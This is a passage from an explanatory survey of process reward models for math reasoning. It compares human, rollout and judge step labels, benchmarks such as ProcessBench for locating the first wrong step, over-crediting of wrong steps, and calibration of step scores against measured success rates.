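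More surprisingly, the outcome-trained model agreed with the step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels only 77% of the time, although it was trained without step labels. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a correct step is easier for a network than working out the answer. Part of the gap arises because the two kinds of label differ before the first mistake. If the first mistake comes at step 4, steps 1 to 3 have a step label of 1 but an outcome label of 0. The value may still be high at those steps, in which case a good value estimate will match the step label even if the model has learned nothing about steps. This can't explain the whole gap, because the same pattern appeared at the last step, where no later mistake is possible.

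Agreement on 85% of steps is encouraging, but this average does not measure how often the model finds the first mistake. The validation set had 913 steps in 162 solutions, so the model disagreed with the labels on about 137 steps. Depending on how those disagreements were spread across solutions, it could have misplaced many first mistakes or only a few. Uesato and colleagues also warned that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong reasoning seldom leads to a right answer.

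After Uesato and colleagues removed the least reliable annotators, pairs of annotators agreed on the location of the first mistake in 92% of cases. For solutions with a correct final answer, they agreed 87% of the time on whether the reasoning was sound, but this was only modestly better than chance because most such solutions are sound.

### 800,000 labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, GPT-4 before any reinforcement learning. They took the problems from MATH, a much harder collection than GSM8K. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, compared with fewer than 10,000 step labels in the earlier study.

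Annotators labelled each step positive, negative or neutral. A positive step had to be correct, reasonable, easy to verify and a move towards the solution. A neutral step met the first three conditions but made no progress. In practice, annotators also used the neutral label for steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. All other steps were negative, so a negative step was not always false. The annotators knew the correct final answer but did not see a worked solution. Seeing one might have biased them towards its method.

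For most of the project, the annotators saw solutions that had wrong final answers but high scores from the current PRM. Each contained at least one mistake that the PRM had missed, so labelling it was especially useful. An annotator stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues chose this rule partly to keep the comparison with outcome labels simple. For a right solution, both kinds of label give the same information. For a wrong one, both show that there is a mistake, and the step labels also show where it is. Stopping early also reduced the labelling work.

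A more basic reason to stop labelling at the first mistake is that later steps inherit the error, so it becomes unclear what it would mean for one of them to be correct, as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out. For example, a subtraction from a wrong total can be done correctly and still give a wrong result. The drawback of stopping is that the PRM never trains on steps after a first mistake. Its scores for those steps are extrapolations, so a second red step in a coloured solution means little.

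Even the choice of first mistake depends on the labelling instructions. *LeanPRM* (2026), which checks proofs using the proof language Lean, labels the first step that is not *justified*. Under that rule, a true statement given without a reason counts as an error, so the first error can come earlier than it would for an annotator who marks only gaps that threaten the proof.

The PRM gives each step a probability of being correct. Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities to score a whole solution, counting neutral steps as correct. They evaluated the PRM by *best-of-N selection*, in which they sampled N solutions to each problem, kept the highest-scoring one and checked its final answer. With N = 1,860, the chosen answer was right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. Using the lowest step score instead of the product gave 77.6%.

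An outcome-trained model did only slightly better than majority voting, which takes the most common answer, and the PRM's lead over both grew with the number of solutions per problem. On questions from recent American science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome-trained model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The two models had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using the large PRM instead of human annotators to label the solutions. Training on step labels again gave better results at every amount of data they tried. They thought the earlier study had found no clear difference because it had so few step labels.

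*Let's Verify Step by Step* attributes the result to the step labels, which show where a solution went wrong. A model trained on outcomes has to work that out for itself. This is a reasonable account of why the PRM learned more, but the paper does not measure how often the PRM picked the right step. It gives more hand-picked examples instead. In one, the PRM accepted a strange justification but gave a low score to the false step after it. In another, it missed a counting error. The solution counted five ways for two people to swap balls of the same colour, but the second person would have two such balls to choose from.

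### Choosing the best solution does not test location

A product doesn't depend on the order of its factors, so if someone shuffled the PRM's step scores within every solution, the PRM would choose the same solutions and the result would still be exactly 78.2%. Shuffling wouldn't change a solution's lowest step score either. The 2021 verifier selects solutions using only the score at the last token, so it would make the same selections if random numbers replaced all the other scores.

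Suppose a maths problem asks how much change Ana gets if she buys eight pens at $3 each, receives $4 off the total and pays with a $50 note. Two invented scorers, P and Q, give the same scores to the right solution but different scores to the wrong one.

| Step | Right solution | Score from P and Q | Wrong solution | Score from P | Score from Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 3 = 24 | 0.95 | 8 × 3 = 24 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
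| 2 | 24 − 4 = 20 | 0.90 | 24 + 4 = 28 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 50 − 20 = 30 | 0.95 | 50 − 28 = 22 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Product | | 0.81 | | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Both scorers choose the right solution by the same wide margin. Q gives its low score to step 2, where the solution adds the discount instead of subtracting it, while P gives its low score to step 3, which is a correct subtraction. P may be detecting that $22 is an unusual amount of change without identifying the cause, and best-of-N selection would never penalise P for putting the low score on the wrong step.

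Best-of-N is still a demanding test of whether a verifier can detect that something is wrong with a solution, because the chance that some wrong solution gets a high score grows with N. The 6-billion-parameter verifier from 2021 improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then got worse, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to this effect. The PRM kept improving at far larger N, so it must be good at detecting wrong solutions.

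A scorer that is good at judging whole solutions is often, but not always, good at locating errors. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests how well models evaluate the runs of tool-using agents, finds a clear positive correlation between accuracy on whole runs and on single steps. But some models with similar accuracy on whole runs, around 57%, differ markedly on steps. Zhang and colleagues measure the two abilities separately, reporting both a PRM's best-of-8 results and how well it finds the first wrong step.

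### From the chance of success to a human verdict

The pictures from 2021 and 2023 look nearly the same, but a red patch means something different in each. The 2021 score predicts whether the generator will reach the right answer, while the 2023 score predicts how a person would judge a step, regardless of what the generator would do next.

In the five-step example from the beginning, step 2 is true but leads into a dead end, and step 3 is the first false statement. A perfect version of the 2021 verifier would lower its score from 0.72 to 0.30 at step 2 and barely change it at step 3. Under the 2023 labels, step 2 would probably be neutral, because it is valid but a poor idea. Neutral counts as correct, so a perfect PRM's score would stay high until step 3. An annotator who found step 2 unreasonable could still label it negative, so the labels don't completely separate false statements from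 bad strategy.

To pick out the wrong step, one looks for the largest drop in a value function's scores, but for the first PRM score below some threshold. When Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label steps for smaller models, they treated a step as wrong if the PRM gave more than a 20% probability to a negative label. They chose this threshold because the PRM leaned towards favourable labels. In a solution with several doubtful steps, changing the threshold can change which step is picked.

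### One-Token Verification

*One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns to scoring every token, but with less computation. A special token, inserted at any point in a solution, switches on a small add-on to the model that wrote the solution. The add-on reads the internal results the model has already stored for the earlier tokens and produces a score between 0 and 1. This takes one pass through the network and leaves the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged.

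The training again uses only final answers, but the target now changes along the solution. For token t of a solution with T tokens, it is

cₜ = 0.5 + (y − 0.5) · t/T

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a wrong solution, the target slides evenly from 0.5 to 0, whether the mistake is in the first line or the last.

Zhuang and colleagues work out what an ideal network would learn from this. With a constant target of y, as in 2021, it would learn the value. With the sliding target it learns a mixture of value, position and expected length. If all solutions had the same length, the ideal score would be

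0.5 + (t/T) · (V − 0.5)

This formula biases a search for the largest drop towards late steps. If the value falls from 0.8 to 0.2 in a single step, the score falls from 0.53 to 0.47 when that step comes a tenth of the way through, but from 0.77 to 0.23 when it comes nine-tenths of the way through. The later drop in score is nine times as large, even though the value falls by the same amount. One could in principle undo the distortion, but that requires knowing the final length and magnifies any noise in the early scores.

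The sliding target works well for choosing answers. Zhuang and colleagues sampled 128 solutions to each problem of the 2024 AIME, discarded the half with the lowest scores and took a weighted vote among the rest. A 4-billion-parameter model got 83.3% right this way, compared with 75.4% for an ordinary majority vote. The constant target, which is the version that estimates value, did slightly worse at 81.4%.

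For three AIME problems, Zhuang and colleagues plot the average score over the course of 32 solutions, with separate curves for right and wrong solutions. Their method separates the two groups more clearly than the older PRMs do. Comparing solutions to the same problem also rules out the explanation that the scorer has only learned which problems are hard. But averaging hides where individual solutions go wrong. If one solution fails early and another late, two sharp falls blend into a gentle slope. The sliding target would also produce diverging curves even if the scorer could not locate the mistakes.

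Two further checks come closer to individual errors. Zhuang and colleagues edited a short solution and found that the score rose for versions that remained correct and fell for versions with changed numbers or broken logic. They give no figures for this and do not report whether the fall began at the edit. They also print six coloured solutions, including one right and one wrong attempt at the same geometry problem. The score declines near the end of both attempts, so a decline alone does not show that a solution contains an error. They name better targets as future work, including ones that allow for late slips and for mistakes that the model can still reverse.

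## Process reward models tested on finding the first wrong step

OpenAI had paid people for 800,000 step labels, which few research groups could afford. Most later PRMs therefore learned from labels that a language model produced automatically. The most common automatic label depends on whether the solution can still reach the right answer after a step, rather than whether the step is correct.

### Labels made by finishing the solution

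Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) defined the quality of a step in *Math-Shepherd* as its potential to lead to the right answer. To label a step, they cut the solution off after it and had another model, the completer, finish the solution eight times. The *soft* label is the share of completions that reach the right answer, which is the step's measured value. The *hard* label is 1 if any completion reaches the right answer and 0 if none do. They labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems this way and trained their PRM on the hard labels.

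If the value after a step is p, the chance that the step gets a hard label of 1 is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With eight completions, the hard label marks a step correct 57% of the time for p = 0.10 and 94% of the time for p = 0.30, so a wrong step often passes even if the completer recovers from it only occasionally. In the opening five-step example, the value after the first false statement is 0.28, and the hard label marks that step correct 93% of the time. The first 0 falls on step 3, the true first error, in 7% of cases, on step 4 in 58%, and on step 5 in 29%.

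The opposite mistake occurs when a sound step comes before a hard part. Suppose the completer solves an olympiad problem one time in 20, and a solution begins with a sound first line. All eight completions from that line fail 66% of the time, and when they do, the line gets a 0. Step 4 of the example, which builds on a false statement, also has a value of 0.05, so it gets a 0 just as often. More rollouts can't distinguish the two steps, because their values are the same.

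As the number of rollouts N grows, the hard label approaches 1 for every step from which success is possible, so fewer sound steps are marked wrong but more wrong steps are marked correct. Peiyi Wang and colleagues compared hard labels with their own hand labels for 160 GSM8K steps. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were 86% accurate at N = 4 and less accurate at larger N, which they attributed to wrong steps being marked correct. The 86% may overstate the quality of the full dataset, which was labelled with a 7-billion-parameter completer and also included the harder MATH problems. The labels were also markedly worse when the completer hadn't seen the test questions in training.

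In the paper's showcase example, the PRM gives a high score to a wrong step. The problem, from a Hungarian school exam, involves the first six terms of a sequence that starts at 18 and changes by d each time. The terms add up to 108 + 15d, but the second step of the solution that the PRM correctly ranked higher gives 108 + 30d, at least as printed in the paper. The PRM scored this step 0.85. The solution still reaches the right answer, so a label based on success would probably have marked the step as correct too.

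### Searching for the first failing prefix

Sampling completions after every step takes a lot of compute. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the compute needed with OmegaPRM, an algorithm that finds the error by binary search. It takes a solution with a wrong final answer and samples eight completions from the midpoint. If any of them reaches the correct answer, the algorithm searches the second half for the error, and otherwise the first half. It then repeats the process on that half. In the paper's illustration, completions succeed 25% of the time after step 4, 50% after step 6 and never after step 7, so three checks place the error at step 7.

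Checking all M steps with k completions each takes kM completions, while bisection takes about k log₂ M. OmegaPRM also stores its completions in a tree for reuse and prioritizes wrong solutions that branch from prefixes with a high success rate. With the same compute, OmegaPRM produced 75 times as many labels as checking every step.

Luo and colleagues say the search works "assuming no false positives or negatives". When that assumption fails, bisection can end up further from the true error than a check of every step. Suppose the error is in the second half and the value at the midpoint is 0.10. There is a 43% chance that all eight completions from the midpoint fail, in which case the search moves to the first half and never checks the second half again. To make such mistakes rarer, Luo and colleagues left out questions that were very easy or very hard for the model, but they acknowledged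 that the labels remained noisy.

Even without noise, the search finds the step after which success becomes practically impossible. This is close to the point where recovery is lost, which in the five-step example comes after the first error. Luo and colleagues evaluated their PRM mainly by using its scores to weight votes among 64 solutions. With Gemini Pro on MATH problems, this method got 69.4% of answers right, compared with 67.6% using a PRM trained on OpenAI's human labels and 67.2% using an ordinary majority vote. Like best-of-N selection, weighted voting does not test whether a PRM can locate the first wrong step.

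### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether models can find the first wrong step in a solution. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions: 400 to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each to problems from MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, so the errors occurred naturally. Because some models break a line after every equation and others write long paragraphs, Zheng and colleagues had another model divide all the solutions into steps of comparable size.

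Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics then marked the earliest error in each solution or labeled the solution error-free. An error could be a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing justification that affected the solution's validity. Unlike OpenAI's annotators, they could see a reference solution, because they hesitated too much on the hard problems without one. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators out of at most five agreed, and discarded about 30%. Even among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators all agreed only 47.8% of the time. The benchmark therefore probably leaves out many of the most debatable errors.

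If a system names exactly the first wrong step in a share a of the faulty solutions and accepts a share b of the sound ones, its score is

F1 = 2ab/(a + b)

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, so it is low if either is low. A system that accepts everything has b = 1 and a = 0, so its F1 is 0. For PRMs that give only a numerical score, Zheng and colleagues counted a step as wrong if its score fell below a cut-off. They chose the cut-off that worked best on the GSM8K solutions and used it throughout.

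The annotators also found errors in some solutions with right final answers. The share was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. This is a problem for labels from rollouts, which depend only on whether the final answer is right. On the hardest problems, perhaps half of the completions counted as successes contain a mistake.

### Rollouts, judges and people as labellers

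The Qwen team at Alibaba, which built ProcessBench, had been training PRMs on rollout labels and getting disappointing results. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared three sources of labels. They labelled the steps of 860,000 solutions twice, once using eight rollouts per step and once using a prompted 72-billion-parameter model as a judge. For human labels, they used 264,000 examples from PRM800K. They trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each set and also tested how well each PRM chose the best of eight solutions.

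| Source of labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1, average | F1 on GSM8K | Omni-MATH errors located | Sound Omni-MATH solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 65.9% | 40.1 | 74.0 | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| Judge | 65.3% | 46.5 | 60.9 | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| People | 64.9% | 56.5 | 68.2 | 29.8% | 86.3% |

The PRM trained on human labels did best on ProcessBench with less than a third of the data, though its labels were also for different solutions. The rollout and judge labels can be compared more directly because they were for the same text. The three PRMs ranked in the reverse order on best-of-8, but the differences there were small, and all three did worse than a majority vote, which got 66.2%.

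The results on individual datasets are consistent with the two labelling mistakes. On GSM8K, where the completer seldom fails from a correct step, rollout labels produced the best of the three PRMs. On Omni-MATH, the same PRM wrongly flagged errors in almost half of the correct solutions, which would be expected if many correct steps in its training data were labelled 0 because the rest of the problem was hard. Another PRM, trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data, had the opposite problem, accepting 95.0% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but locating only 4.0% of the errors. Rollout labels can therefore make a PRM too strict or too lenient, depending on the completer and the problems.

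Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve the rollout labels by requiring more than one successful completion before a step counted as correct. The PRM did worse on both tests as this requirement got stricter. It did better when they kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the error was, which were only about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on those solutions located errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

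The team released two PRMs built this way from a larger dataset. These models did especially well on flawed solutions with right answers, the cases that rollouts handle worst. On 259 such solutions from Omni-MATH, they found the first wrong step in 56.0% and 64.5% of cases, compared with 1.2% for the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data and 28.2% for the one trained on human labels. Most of the improvement presumably comes from the judge, since many of these steps would have passed with rollouts alone.

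### PRMs against prompted judges

ProcessBench also allows a direct comparison between PRMs and general models given only a prompt to criticise the solution paragraph by paragraph. The scores below are from December 2024, except those of the two released Qwen PRMs, which are from January 2025.

| System | Kind | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM, rollout labels | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
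| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Judge, reasoning model | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM, rollouts and judge agree | 82.4 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM, rollouts and judge agree | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| o1-mini | Judge, reasoning model | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The earlier PRMs located errors acceptably in grade-school solutions but poorly in olympiad ones. Zheng and colleagues blamed the rollout labels, which depend on the model that generated the solutions and can be misleading when a solution reaches the right answer despite a wrong step. The best judges did far better and could also explain the error. They also had the advantage of more computation, since a judge can work through the mathematics before answering, whereas a PRM of this kind scores all the steps in one pass. For the open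 judges, Zheng and colleagues also took a majority vote over eight answers.

Judging is hard for a small model, however. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 19.9 when prompted as a judge. Training the same model into the 7B PRM in the table raised the score to 73.5.

The 2026 results don't set a clear new record. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, used only the 400 GSM8K solutions. Their best combination of model and method located 80.7% of the errors and accepted 95.3% of the sound solutions, an F1 of 87.4. That is level with the larger Qwen PRM and below o1-mini on the same solutions. But the best model they tested, DeepSeek-V3.2, is well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so o1-mini's 87.9 is best read as an old record rather than a limit on what judges can do.

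In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a judge for computer code that wrote bug reports in ordinary language and helped people evaluate code from ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reports that evaluators preferred its criticism to that of human reviewers in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors, and that it caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. It also invented bugs, which could mislead reviewers. Reviewers working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer. Reviewers can check a written report because it makes a definite claim about the code, whereas a low PRM score only indicates where to look.

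### Wrong steps with high scores

The Qwen PRMs did well on ProcessBench, but the 7B version accepted most of the wrong steps on another benchmark, PRMBench. PRMBench contains errors that a language model introduced into solutions and people then checked, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found that the Qwen PRM accepted 95.4% of the correct steps but also 69.3% of the wrong ones, a problem they call *over-crediting*. GenPRM, another PRM, had less of this problem. It rejected 73.9% of the wrong steps, but also nearly half of the correct ones.

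Agrawal and colleagues attribute over-crediting partly to unbalanced training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the full solutions are. A network trained to classify individual steps from such data can do well by favoring the label "correct". This explanation is plausible, but the Qwen PRM was trained on a different dataset, whose balance they don't report.

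Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of possible next steps that follow the same prefix, teaching it to score the right step higher. To get enough difficult pairs, they took later steps from the same solution and treated them as wrong continuations of the earlier prefix. These steps may well be true. For example, one might give the final root of an equation before the algebra that leads to it. PRISM therefore also teaches the PRM to penalise steps that come too early, which makes the PRM's scores a little harder to interpret as judgements of truth.

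PRISM cut the share of wrong steps that passed from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised the share of correct steps that failed from 4.3% to 12.7%. Ordinary training on extra data, one step at a time, cut the share of wrong steps that passed only to 67.0%. Agrawal and colleagues consider the trade worthwhile because a wrong step with a high score can misdirect a search, while a correct step with a low score mostly slows it down. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) supports the concern about search, finding that noise in PRM scores increasingly favours hopeless prefixes as the reasoning gets deeper.

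The trade-off changes if the aim is to find the first error, because a PRM then has to accept every step before the error and reject the error itself. Suppose the PRM judges each step independently, with the error rates above. If two correct steps precede the error, the original PRM identifies the right step 28% of the time and the PRISM version 40%. With eight correct steps, the figures are 22% and 18%, because the stricter PRISM version has usually raised a false alarm by then. Real judgements aren't independent, and Agrawal and colleagues also report improvements on ProcessBench, where many errors come early. But the calculation suggests that false alarms matter as much as missed errors in long solutions.

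Agrawal and colleagues also write that PRMs reward fluency and local plausibility more than correctness, but their experiments don't isolate fluency. A PRM may give a high score to a wrong step because it reads well or because the mistake is hard to see. Researchers could separate these explanations by rewriting the same steps in better and worse prose to see whether the scores change, or by comparing the scores of a clumsy but valid step and a polished but invalid one.

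Zhang and colleagues found that four open PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in over 40% of solutions, and concluded that these PRMs had drifted towards judging outcomes. This isn't clear evidence that PRMs recognise answers instead of checking steps, because a PRM trained on rollouts should score roughly this way. The value of a failed solution reaches its minimum once the wrong answer is on the page. An outcome-trained model that had never seen a step label, applied to increasingly long parts of each solution, averaged 38.9 on ProcessBench, more than several of the PRMs. The low final scores therefore show that many PRMs behave like value functions, but not whether they respond to style.

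### Where an error enters and where it shows

A wrong step can look reasonable until its consequences appear. If a solution treats "twice as many" as "two more", the next few lines may be consistent with that mistake, and the first line that looks wrong could be one that gives a negative number of apples. Wang and colleagues argue that checkers which read forwards and stop at the first line they reject will often flag that line rather than the original mistake.

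This gap arises because real checkers miss plausible mistakes. With a perfect checker it would not exist, since the first error is by definition false or does not follow from the text before it. PRMs like Qwen's can't easily correct a missed mistake because they read from left to right and score each step using only the text up to the end of that step. A judge can read the whole solution and then return to an earlier step.

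Wang and colleagues' method, Progression-aware Reasoning Origin, uses a judge to check whether each step follows from the text before it and whether the next step can follow from it. Where the two answers conflict, the method splits the text into smaller steps and checks again. It then picks up to five suspect steps, rewrites each one, and checks whether the inconsistency disappears. The judge chooses among them based on the results.

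The new method hardly helped on GSM8K solutions, where F1 changed by −0.2 to +1.1 points, depending on the model, compared with a method that only reads forwards. The gains were larger on medical reasoning with deliberately introduced errors. With Qwen2.5-32B, the new method located 40.0% of errors, up from 27.6%, but accepted 71.1% of sound solutions, down from 81.8%. In an arithmetic task of adjustable depth, the forward method scored 99.4% at depth 2 and 46.6% at depth 8, while the new method scored 98.4% and 56.5%. The new method's advantage at depth 8 supports the idea that errors become harder to trace as more reasoning builds on them.

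Noticing that two neighbouring steps don't fit together is of little use without a way to decide which one is wrong. The full method located 68.1% of the errors in GSM8K solutions, and a version with none of the additions located 56.3%. When Wang and colleagues kept the check on the next step but removed the choice among suspect steps, the method located 44.9%.

### Learning locations from final answers

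Rollouts don't directly measure whether a step is wrong, and human labeling is expensive, so some researchers have tried to train PRMs to locate errors using only whether final answers are right or wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* assumes that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one step is wrong. Its PRM estimates the probability pₜ that each prefix contains an error, and training compares a combination of these probabilities with whether the final answer is correct.

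The obvious combination is the largest pₜ, but a PRM trained that way soon gave meaningful scores only at the end. The full solution contains all the earlier text, so a network can predict the outcome from it and ignore every shorter prefix. In other words, the PRM had turned into an outcome model. The authors replaced the maximum with a weighted average,

Σ wₜpₜ, with wₜ proportional to exp(pₜ/α)

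A small α puts most of the weight on the prefixes that look worst, but every prefix keeps some weight. The resulting PRMs identified errors better than other PRMs trained only on outcomes. But the rule is doubtful on hard problems. In ProcessBench, about half of the right answers to Omni-MATH problems come from solutions with a wrong step, and training would treat every step in those solutions as correct.

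The rule also assumes that an error, once made, stays in the solution. Reasoning models often go back and correct themselves. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, allow for this by estimating two probabilities at each step. The *break* probability αₜ is the chance that the step spoils reasoning that was valid until then, and the *repair* probability βₜ is the chance that it fixes an earlier error. If gₜ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

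gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)βₜ

Suppose the reasoning is valid with probability 0.95. A step with a break probability of 0.60 and a repair probability of 0.05 lowers that to 0.38. A later step that flags the mistake, with a repair probability of 0.70 and a break probability of 0.02, raises it to 0.81. Human step labels train gₜ directly where they exist, and final answers train it at the last step. The break probability looks like a good candidate for locating the first error because it covers only the damage done by the step itself.

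Gan and colleagues compared their method with *pseudo-labels*, a common way to extend a small set of human labels. A PRM labels more solutions itself, then trains on the labels it is most confident about. A PRM that confidently approves wrong steps may therefore train on its own mistakes. The new method did better than the other PRMs they tested at guiding a search, choosing among solutions and providing rewards for reinforcement learning. On average, it beat Qwen's January 2025 PRM by 5.6% in search and 2.1% in reinforcement learning. These tests measure how often a model gets the right answer, and in the Qwen team's study the labels that did best on such a test were the worst for locating errors.

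### Planting a known error

All these comparisons depend on labels from people, rollouts or judges, any of which can be wrong. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, avoid this problem by building solutions with an error at a known step. They start with a chain of logical deductions verified by a symbolic prover, a program that checks formal proofs. They then alter one step, for example by changing its conclusion or applying a rule backwards, and recompute all the later steps as if the altered step were true. A language model then turns the original and altered chains into ordinary prose, using the same names and background for both.

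Suppose every smith owns a forge, forge owners pay a fire tax, and everyone else is exempt. Ada is a smith, so she owns a forge and pays the tax. The altered chain says that Ada owns no forge and is therefore exempt. The only wrong step is the claim that she owns no forge. The exemption follows correctly from that claim, so a checker that looks only for consistency between neighbouring lines will find nothing wrong with the last step.

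The ground truth is more reliable than a human label because the error's location is known from how the example was constructed. It doesn't depend on annotators agreeing or on a model's ability to recover from the error. For most kinds of error, the prover also confirms that the altered conclusion can't be derived from the earlier steps, which rules out harmless changes. For changes to the direction of a rule or the order of steps, a separate check confirms the violation. The later steps are recomputed after the change, so a scorer can't find the error just by detecting a contradiction in the later text, as it could if only a number had been changed.

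Chi and Wang gave 100 such chains, each with seven to ten steps, to general models acting as judges.

| Judge | Steps classified correctly | First error located |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 94.1% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 47.9% | 16.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.2% | 10.3% |

Guessing a step at random would find the first error 10% to 14% of the time. Kimi K2.5 did no better than chance, although it classified 63% of the steps correctly. GPT-5 classified nearly seven in eight steps correctly but missed the first error in more than 40% of chains. Accuracy on single steps is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge can find where the reasoning went wrong.

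Training a small Llama model on 20,000 of the chains with planted errors also raised its average ProcessBench score from 4.1 to 19.2. The gain is notable because the chains contain no mathematics, but PRMs trained on mathematical solutions score far higher. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their errors come from a limited set of templates and that the method suits subjects with an explicit logical form. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones in how easily a model recovers from them, as the experiments on slips in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning suggested.

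The location of a planted error is known, but to learn whether an error mattered, researchers have to continue the solution with and without it. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models identify the first wrong step in their own failed solutions and restart from just before it. When the model chose well and the text it kept had no errors, new attempts succeeded nearly twice as often as when the text still contained an error.

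## Do step scores match measured success rates?

Many PRMs learn from rollouts, so their scores should match the share of rollouts that succeed. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Know What You Don't Know*. They had six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, write eight solutions to each problem. To measure success rates, they cut each solution after every step and had the model that wrote it continue from each cut eight times.

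The problems came from MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, and from the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. The three PRMs were the Qwen team's 7B model, the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data, and ReasonEval, which also scores steps for redundancy. The main results are for the Qwen PRM.

### Two measures of error

Here, the Brier score is the average squared gap between a prefix's score and its measured value. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups prefixes into bins by score, then averages the gap between each bin's average score and average measured value, weighting each bin by its number of prefixes. Four invented prefixes show the difference.

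| Prefix | Score | Measured value | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.0225 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.4225 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.0625 |
| D | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The Brier score is the average of the last column, 0.14. For the ECE, A and B share a bin with an average score of 0.90 and an average measured value of 0.50, a gap of 0.40. C and D share a bin in which both averages are 0.25, so the gap is 0. Each bin holds half the prefixes, so the ECE is 0.20.

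If C and D are the same solution before and after a bad step, the chance of success fell from 0.50 to 0 and the score didn't move, yet this bin adds nothing to the ECE. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports ECE but doesn't use it to choose between methods, because even a constant score can have an ECE of 0. The Brier score counts both errors, but in practice it can't quite reach 0, because the noise in eight rollouts adds as much as 0.03 even for a perfect value function.

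### Too high, but not evenly

The table gives the Qwen PRM's ECE on solutions written by each model. The "repaired" columns give the ECE after quantile regression, a correction explained below.

| Solver | MATH500: attempts right | ECE, raw | ECE, repaired | AIME: attempts right | ECE, raw | ECE, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 |
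| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.237 | 0.152 | 2.7% | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 | 0.141 | 9.3% | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 | 0.086 | 8.9% | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.131 | 0.091 | 7.8% | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 | 0.086 | 14.1% | 0.508 | 0.069 |

On AIME, nearly all the error came from scores that were too high. For R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, these overestimates accounted for 97% of the Brier score and averaged about 50 percentage points.

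Park and colleagues say the PRM overestimates success more on harder problems and for weaker solvers. The pattern for harder problems holds for five of the six solvers. The pattern for weaker solvers holds on MATH500 but not on AIME, where the PRM's error was largest for R1-Qwen-7B, the best solver, and smallest for Llama-3.2-1B, the worst. Perhaps many of Llama-3.2-1B's steps on AIME problems were visibly wrong and got low scores, while R1-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, wrote sound steps that still didn't lead to the answer.

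The scores of bare problems, before any solution begins, are more extreme. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

n = log(0.01) / log(1 − p)

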